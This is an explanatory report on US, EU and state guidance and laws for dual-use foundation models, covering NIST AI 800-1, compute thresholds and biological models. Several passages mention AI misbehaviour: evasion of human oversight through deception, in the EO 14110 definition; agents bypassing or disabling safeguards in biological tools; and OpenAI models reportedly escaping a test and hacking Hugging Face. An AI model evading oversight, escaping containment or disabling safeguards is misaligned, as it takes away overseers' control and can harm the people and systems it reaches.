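# Guidance for dual-use foundation models: assessing and managing the risks of general-purpose AI

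## Where the guidance came from and what it asks developers to do

Guidance for dual-use foundation models is advice, and in some places law, on how companies should assess and limit the harm people could do with general-purpose AI. A dual-use foundation model has many ordinary uses, such as writing, programming and research, but could also help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Governments and AI developers have written guidance on such models since 2023. A central US text is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. The guidance is voluntary and exists only in draft.

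### Foundation models and the word "dual-use"

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Most of their initial training uses self-supervision, meaning the model learns from the data itself, without human labels. A language model, for instance, repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model according to what the text actually contains.

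A model stores what it learns as numbers called parameters, and large models have many billions of them. The more common term in policy documents is "weights", which for most purposes means the same thing. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and also change it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 operations.

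Fine-tuning is further training on new data after the main training has ended. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, second draft, 2025) lists two common reasons for it in the glossary, adapting a model to a particular task and mildly changing its behaviour. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on medical records. The technique matters for misuse because someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

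The term "dual-use" is older than AI policy. In export control, it describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and exporters of such items may need a licence. A precision machine tool, for example, can cut parts for cars or missiles. Biologists use the term somewhat differently. By 2011, two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets. During the argument over whether to publish the work, the US government adopted a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results could be misapplied to do serious harm. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), President Biden told officials to draw on that policy's successor when writing guidance on computer-based biological research.

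"Dual-use" has much the same meaning in AI policy as in biology. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, a press release of July 2024, explains that people sometimes call foundation models dual-use "because of their potential for both benefit and harm". The legal definition is much narrower than that description, which would cover almost any tool.

### Executive Order 14110

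President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), combines several conditions. The developer has trained the model on broad data, generally with self-supervision. The model has at least tens of billions of parameters and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Three examples of harm follow:

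- The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets, by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically.
- It permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The list is open-ended, since it begins with "such as by". The definition also covers models that seem harmless in ordinary use. A model meets it even if the developer has added safeguards, such as filters or refusal training, to make misuse harder. This is presumably because safeguards don't remove the underlying ability, so a user who gets around them can still use it.

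NIST AI 800-1 adopted the whole definition of a dual-use foundation model, including evasion of human control, which needs no malicious user. But the guidance covers only deliberate misuse, and a footnote in the second draft excludes accidental harms. If a model escaped its developer's control unprompted, it would meet the definition, but the guidance would not cover the resulting harm.

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to write guidelines for AI developers. The guidelines were to cover red-teaming (structured testing in which a team tries to make a model or its safeguards fail) and to help with "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models".

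The guidelines were voluntary, but President Biden tied a reporting requirement to them. He used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require companies developing these models to report to the government, including the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which was 10^26 operations for most models.

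### Safety, security and trustworthiness

The glossary of NIST AI 800-1 has no entries for "safety", "security" or "trustworthiness". NIST had already discussed them in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI.

Trustworthiness is the broadest term in that framework. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, meaning that its makers manage harmful bias. Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system has protections against unauthorised access and use that preserve its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

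The White House's 2024 memorandum distinguished safety from security somewhat differently. Its definition of "AI safety" covers harm from malicious use as well as from accidents, failures and unintended behaviour, so it includes stopping a customer from getting help with a pathogen. "AI security" means protecting AI systems, including their training data, from attack, theft and damage, which includes stopping a thief from copying a model's weights. Most of NIST AI 800-1 is about safety in this sense, but one of its objectives is about security.

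### The seven objectives

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, wrote the first draft, which NIST published on 26 July 2024, the last day of its 270-day deadline. On the same day NIST released other products of the executive order, including a companion to the Risk Management Framework that lists 12 risks of generative AI and just over 200 possible actions to address them. In October 2024 the White House memorandum gave the institute a further 180 days to issue guidance on dual-use foundation models, including how to measure biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and how to test whether safeguards work.

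Both drafts are mainly for the initial developer, the organisation that first trains the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reasoned that this organisation has the most insight into the model's design and abilities, can act early, and controls how others first get access. The seven objectives, in the order and sense of the second draft, are these:

1. Before developing the model, identify who might misuse it and how, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be.
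2. Plan which measures each dangerous ability would call for, and make sure that the development schedule leaves the time and resources for them.
3. If theft or other unauthorised access would add to the risk, protect the weights and any other information that would help someone recreate the model.
4. Measure the model's abilities at tasks relevant to misuse, and test whether attackers could get past its safeguards.
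5. Put safeguards in place before deployment, assess the residual risk (the risk that remains with those safeguards working), and change or delay the deployment if that risk is too high.
6. After deployment, watch for misuse, respond to it, and make it easy and legally safe for outsiders to report problems.
7. Publish information about the risks and how the organisation manages them, and report incidents of misuse.

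Each objective has three further levels of detail. A practice is a suggested way to reach the objective, and the second draft has twenty. Recommendations describe how to carry out the practice well, and documentation is the record that would show whether the developer did so.

Objective 4 shows how the levels fit together. One of its practices is to red-team the safeguards. Under that practice, the guidance recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker and making the team's task easier if it falls short, for example by giving it more access to the model. The matching documentation describes the team's goal, its members' expertise, and the time, resources and access they had. An outsider could use this to judge whether a failed attack is reassuring or just reflects a weak team.

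Developers may replace a practice with one of their own, ideally with a written explanation of why it works at least as well. The institute also conceded that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science, and that following the practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. The guidance sets no passing standard, so a company that carried out all twenty practices would still decide for itself how much remaining risk to accept.

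### What the second draft changed

The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The institute added an appendix on methods of measuring misuse risk, a long one applying the guidance to chemical and biological weapons, and another long one applying it to cyberattacks. The chemical and biological appendix is about as long as the section that sets out all seven objectives.

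The new draft also gives more weight to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could do without it. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), had already recommended comparing a model's help with that of other tools available to an attacker. In January 2025 the institute made marginal risk part of the document's scope.

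In other revisions, the institute adapted the guidance for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and added a section on eight other groups, including cloud companies, app stores, academics, government agencies and ordinary users. A platform that hosts models, for example, can set terms of service against misuse and monitor for violations.

NIST's list of changes omits an important one. In the first draft, Practice 2.1 was to "identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable", with a threshold for each threat profile. A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, for which task, in what way, and how harm would follow. In the second draft, Practice 2.1 is to match anticipated capabilities with suitable measures, and the developer need only consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". Outsiders can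 hold a company to a threshold written down before training much more easily than to a general reference to risk tolerance, so the second draft is weaker on this point, though it is better on measurement.

The heading of Objective 3 also changed, from managing "the risks of model theft" to protecting the model from unauthorised access "if necessary". The qualification makes sense for open-weight developers, who intend to release the weights.

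### Revocation and present status

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. This ended the compulsory reports, and with them the only duty that President Biden's order had attached to NIST's guidance. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called his predecessor's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

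The revocation did not automatically cancel the draft, because the institute had also based it on the National AI Initiative Act, a statute, and on the October 2024 memorandum. But NIST seems to have published neither a final version nor a notice of withdrawal. Its web page still lists the second draft as open for comment through 15 March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article on the site of the auditing firm BABL AI, carries a note from March 2026 that describes the project as active "as of August 14, 2025". This is weak evidence, because it comes from outside NIST and is well over a year old. The work has probably stalled, though NIST could resume it. Federal interest in the subject continues, and in June 2026 the president signed a further order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register,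 2026).

### Three names for one centre

The body that wrote the drafts has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The second change followed from an executive order. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in the executive branch's correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not in statutes.

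Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines SI as whatever the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence covers. This differs from the field's usual meaning of "superintelligence", which is machines cleverer than people. She found both terms in use at the State and Energy Departments, sometimes on the same page. AI and SI therefore mean the same thing in US government documents, and this report uses "AI" for both from here on.

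CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026. The word "safety" no longer appears in the centre's full name or in the list of tasks on NIST's page about its work, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But much of the work is the same as the institute did under President Biden. The centre is still the main point of contact between AI companies and the government, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

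The 2024 memorandum also listed the autonomy of AI systems among the risks to test, along with effects on privacy and discrimination where appropriate. The centre's current page mentions none of these. It adds the tasks of studying adversaries' AI systems, including possible hidden backdoors, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre is still tasked with writing guidelines, but the page describes them as guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.

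## Why general-purpose models are treated separately from narrow systems

Much of the work NIST AI 800-1 recommends comes before anyone has chosen a use for the model, whereas most safety rules start with a product that has a stated purpose.

### Product safety starts with a use

The maker of a child's car seat states its intended use, such as holding a child of up to 18 kilograms in a passenger car. That use determines which hazards matter, such as a crash at road speed or a buckle that a toddler can open. The hazards determine the tests, and a regulator can set a pass mark for each. It is also fairly clear that the maker is responsible if the seat fails in normal use, or in a misuse the maker should have foreseen, but not if a parent straps it to a motorcycle.

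Engineers assess AI in cars and other machines for particular conditions of use. The developers of a self-driving car, for example, define the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive, and then assess it under those conditions. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" safety, which is typical of work on frontier AI, the most capable general models. Upstream safety concerns abilities that matter whatever the application, such as explaining how to make a bomb or evading human control.

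### What changes with a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model may write a school play, check a contract and find faults in software. The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed this first among the challenges in the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, because people can build a model into systems its developer never considered. Any list of hazards based on expected uses will therefore be incomplete.

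Testing is also harder, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. More data and compute usually improve performance, but the institute warned that they predict particular abilities only imprecisely. People discover some abilities long after a model's release. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, which raised the share that an existing OpenAI model solved from about 18% to about 79% without any change to the model. A safety test from the previous month would have correctly measured what the model could do with the method it used, but underestimated what users could soon do.

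Customers go on changing a general-purpose model after its release by fine-tuning it, connecting it to other software and writing standing instructions for it. With an open-weight model they can do all this without the developer's knowledge, so tests of the original may be a poor guide to how a version retrained to stop refusing requests will behave. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it, a third hosts it and a fourth sells an app that gives dangerous advice, each can blame the others.

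A flaw in a general-purpose model can affect many products. If a phrasing gets past the model's refusals, it may work in dozens of apps built on that model. The app makers can add their own filters, but they usually can't fix the model because they don't have the weights.

### Screening for eye disease with a narrow system and a general one

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It was intended to detect more than mild disease in adults with diabetes, using pictures from one model of camera. It returned one of two results, either referral to a specialist or rescreening in 12 months. The FDA advised against using it on pregnant patients because the disease can progress quickly in pregnancy. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites,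 the program correctly identified about 87% of those with the disease and 90% of those without it.

Suppose a company now offers the same screening by sending the photographs to a general model that accepts images. The company still needs a similar study, because patients face the same hazard of a missed diagnosis, and it has additional things to check. The general model also brings risks unrelated to eye screening.

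| | What needs testing | Who can test it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal classifier | Accuracy on the intended patients and camera; handling of poor images | The manufacturer, with review by a medical regulator | Before sale and after significant changes |
| Screening service built on a general model | The same, plus the effect of how the request is worded, agreement between repeated runs, and behaviour when given something other than a retina | The company selling the service, with the same review | Before sale and whenever the supplier changes the model |
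| The general model itself | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious misuse; whether attackers can get past its safeguards | The initial developer, or outside evaluators with its cooperation | Before release and again when people find new ways to use or modify the model |

The screening company could not do the weapons tests. It has no weapons specialists and no access to a version of the model without safeguards, and the hazard doesn't arise in its clinics. The model's developer cannot test screening with every camera and group of patients for every company that might offer it.

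The screening company can, however, remove most of the misuse risk from its own product by restricting what it can output. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside is. A screening service that can return only "see a specialist" or "come back in 12 months" is safe in the same sense. But these restrictions don't prevent people from misusing the same model through an ordinary chat window.

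A narrow purpose does not guarantee a good product either. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the vendor's validation but much worse in hospitals. Testing before the tool reached hospitals would not have caught that failure, and a general-purpose model doing the same job would need the same checks in hospitals.

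### How the EU gained a separate chapter

The European Commission based its first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, on product safety. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It banned a few practices and placed heavy duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. It also placed heavy duties on AI in products that already needed outside safety checks, including many medical devices. It placed few or no duties on most other systems.

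A large language model did not fit this scheme because it had no particular purpose, so it was not high-risk until someone put it to a high-risk use. The duties would then fall largely on the company that sold the resulting system, which might be a small firm with no access to the model's training data or weights. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, proposed wording under which putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act.

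By December 2022, the governments had changed course and agreed on a position that applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, leaving the details for later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week earlier. Its popularity made the gap in the draft much more obvious, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties specifically for the developers of foundation models.

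The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models were nearly dropped late in the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the risk lay in applications of AI and not in the technology itself, and they wanted codes of conduct for the models instead of untested legal rules. In December, the negotiators compromised by keeping the rules based on use and adding a chapter for general-purpose models. The chapter requires all developers of these models to give information to the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models, and it adds duties for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act's preamble gives a reason close to the argument above, which is that one model may form the basis of many later systems, whose makers need to understand it.

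The EU kept use-based regulation. A company that sells a hiring tool based on a general-purpose model still has the duties that apply to hiring tools, and the model's supplier has different duties.

### The case for regulating uses

The main argument against treating safety as a property of the model itself is that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it (Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is not a model property*, 2024).

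The guidance's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, because the harm is in the webpage or file, which the criminal never shows to the model. A developer could reliably prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails, including legitimate ones such as marketing.

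They make similar arguments about biological weapons and disinformation. Most questions from a would-be bioterrorist would concern ordinary synthetic biology, and the hard parts of an attack include obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the agent. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading social media content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. Someone could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately.

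Narayanan and Kapoor draw four recommendations from this:

- Put most defences where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.
- Assess the marginal risk of releasing a model.
- Use red-teaming as an early warning of what attackers can now do. Whether someone can misuse the model is not worth asking, because the answer is always yes.
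- Let outsiders lead the red-teaming. A developer that discovers a harmful use it cannot prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it has a reason not to look very hard.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to generate them. The essay at first gave intimate images of non-consenting adults as another exception. A reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that this was an example of their rule. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is a reasonable trade-off, because it inconveniences legitimate users much less than refusing to write emails.

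That concession points to a weakness in the biological example, in which a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a terrorist. Developers can reduce risk without being certain of preventing all harm. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help in making a dangerous virus spread more easily, so refusing those requests would block far less legitimate work than refusing all of biology, even if some harmful requests still got through.

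The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked NIST in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the social effects of AI, was harsher. In a paper about military uses, it accused AI companies and safety groups of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods with vague ones of their own. On this view, treating general-purpose models separately is dangerous because it leaves developers to decide what counts as safe.

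In the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute conceded part of the argument, writing that models are only one element of misuse risk and that existing measures such as controls on physical materials may do more to determine the real danger. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call AI transformative and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour many kinds of defence and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

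### Harms that are easier to reduce upstream

Cullen O'Keefe argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Several measures are available only to the initial developer, who chooses the training data, decides whether to publish the weights and can delay a release. App makers cannot do these things later, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

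Downstream defences also vary in strength. A good scanner stops a phishing email before anyone reads it, and if one gets through, the damage is often limited. There is no comparable defence against a contagious virus once someone has released it. Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop, and that was unusually fast. Preventing even a fraction of attempts to release a virus at an earlier stage would therefore be very valuable, although screening orders for synthetic DNA is also an early defence and doesn't depend on the model.

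Developers can also supply some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same observation, that a request may be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it. It proposes checking who users are, for instance through their institution, and letting verified users ask more. A virologist at a known laboratory could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not. Whoever controls access to the model has to make these checks, so they would be hard to impose on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies can monitor accounts on closed models, and that judging hundreds of queries together is much easier than judging one.

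Upstream measures are still not sufficient. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) divides capability controls into three kinds: choosing the training data, altering what the model has learned, and filtering its inputs and outputs during use. Each kind fails in characteristic ways when used alone, and the paper recommends combining them.

The case for treating general-purpose models separately from narrow systems is strongest where the harm is severe and later defences are weak, as with pandemics. It is much weaker for phishing, bad medical advice and unfair hiring, where deployers can see more of the relevant facts. The EU has one set of rules for models and another for uses, which seems about right in principle.

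### Specialised biological models

The arguments so far tie the need for upstream rules to generality, but some narrow models may also be dangerous. Protein language models, such as the widely used ESM-2, learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ChatGPT learned from text. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learned from DNA. Scientists use such models to design drugs and to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Predicting the effects of mutations might also help someone make a virus better at evading immunity.

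The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 leaves narrow models out of its scope, although the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged in a footnote that people can misuse many smaller, domain-specific models. In the chemical and biological appendix, it called specialised models important potential sources of risk but explained that evaluating them typically takes other methods. For example, evaluators can't test a protein model by asking it how to culture a virus, because it doesn't answer questions.

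*NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's comment on NIST's draft guidance, asked NIST to include the largest biological models. It argued that they meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model and are the most likely source of new and especially dangerous pathogens. The draft left these models out, although its appendix already listed novel agents among the threats.

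Rules for general-purpose models are hard to extend to biological models, partly because most biological models are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), a survey of 1,196 models, found that most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, while President Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model required at least tens of billions. Evo 2, with 40 billion, is an exception. Epoch AI also judged that progress in biological models depends more on good data than on compute. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, it is an open question how well compute predicts what these tools can do, so reporting rules designed for chatbots may miss them. Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but compute may still have been the wrong measure.

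The danger these models pose is uncertain. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, from the research organisation RAND, describes an earlier assessment that rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", indicating high concern about misuse, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they needed a closer look. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models in its survey, and more than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models. The low figure is partly misleading, because many biological models have little potential for misuse and need no safeguards.

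Evidence also suggests that the technology is still limited. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that biological foundation models still struggle with cases unlike their training data, particularly the effects of viral mutations. A good design is also not enough to make a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Candace S.Y., 2026) stresses that the risk also depends on the user's expertise and intent, and on access to laboratories and materials, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context applies here too.

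Many biological tools require users to write code, prepare data and interpret technical results, but this need for expertise may be a shrinking barrier. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents, which are general language models that can use other software to carry out tasks. The agents could choose biological tools and begin to operate them, though the study did not establish that they could complete a dangerous design.

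The division between general and narrow models also weakens when a general-purpose agent can use biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that the combination may create risks that neither shows when tested alone. The general model could make an existing tool usable by more people, and the tool could give an expert's agent better designs than a language model alone. The Forum recommends evaluating the two together. It adds that safeguards inside the biological tool probably won't be enough, because an agent may bypass or disable them. A guideline that covers only general models would therefore still need to consider narrow ones, as the Johns Hopkins center also argued.

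### Leaving hazardous data out of training

The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and people, from the model's training data. Anyone can download the model, so the developers can't rely on filters or account checks. Leaving out the data is one of the few safeguards that remain after release. Two recent studies tested how well it works.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viral sequences. They held back one species from a group of closely related viruses and trained the model on the others. After less than an hour of computing on one high-end chip, the model predicted the missing species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in its original training. More distant relatives were much harder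 to predict. In one of two experiments, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on the rest of a viral family did not significantly improve the model's predictions for the group they had held back.

The team also compared the model's predictions about viral mutations with laboratory results. After about 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning, the average correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is a large improvement, but the predictions were still poor. The team had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so they could not measure how much the filtering had reduced the model's accuracy.

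*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares protein models of the ESM-2 design, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral data. Filtering out the viral data made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results on viral mutations by 0.12.

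In the 650-million-parameter model, removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses (0.11% of the data) reduced average performance at predicting viral sequences nearly two thirds as much as removing 4.8% of the data did. But most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about mutations in the influenza family hardly changed.

Further training on the missing data undid the filter, restoring nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 in rented computing, even for the largest model. By the usual rule of thumb, this took less than half a percent of the original training compute. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might last longer in much bigger models. The experiments used one model design, with a single training run for each model, and measured prediction rather than anyone's ability to cause harm.

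Filtering alone is therefore a weak safeguard when the missing data is easy to find, but the same result suggests that controlling data could work. The models needed examples from a viral family to perform well on it and did not readily learn it from other families, which fits the difficulty Wei and colleagues had with distant relatives. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the data or the models. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND researchers have a similar idea, in which legitimate scientists would get tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse and other data would stay public.

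Such controls would be most effective for data that laboratories have not yet produced, since most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. They would also slow some useful research. People may also get around them, because the Frontier Model Forum notes that agents could help rebuild parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software.

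## Deciding which models are covered

NIST AI 800-1 is voluntary, so a developer who isn't sure whether it applies can follow the parts that seem useful. A law with fines has to define more clearly which models it covers. Governments have used four main criteria: the number of parameters in a model, its training compute, its measured capability, and the developer's revenue. Most rules combine two of them.

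### The line in each rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined dual-use foundation models as having, among other things, at least tens of billions of parameters and dangerous abilities. Its reporting requirement used training compute instead, presumably because nobody can confirm the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. The order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. The order is no longer in force, but NIST's online glossary still has its definition under *dual-use foundation model*.

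The EU AI Act places its heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. To help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, the Commission uses 10^23 operations as a guide.

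California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database). The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a model's attempts at a task receive scores) and other material modifications. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

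New York took longer to reach the same figures. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models produced by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. An early text from the New York State Senate had covered distilled models regardless of compute cost.

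The legislature replaced these provisions in 2026, before the law took effect. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no cost test and does not mention distillation. It also exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from another law firm, notes that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue threshold of $500 million.

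Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, had definitions almost identical to California's, and the signed law kept the same figures.

| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Status in December 2026 |
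|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, definition | At least tens of billions of parameters, plus dangerous ability | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | None | In force |
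| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Amended in 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Signed in July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

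California's definitions seem not to have changed in 2026. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). There is no sign that the legislature changed the law's scope in response. The EU also appears not to have changed which models its rules cover, despite pressure to do so.

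### Counting the operations

The rule of thumb from the first section can be written as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing the tokens of a long text with one another, but it is usually accurate enough to show whether a model is above or below a threshold.

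Three published models make good test cases. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Its smaller relative, Llama 3 70B, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. These figures, used as an example in the first section, give about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. But it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which a small part of the network picks a few blocks of parameters for each token and leaves the rest idle. Only 32 billion parameters do any work on a given token, and Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens:

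6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

Mistakenly using the full trillion parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25, about 31 times the correct figure and well above the EU's threshold.

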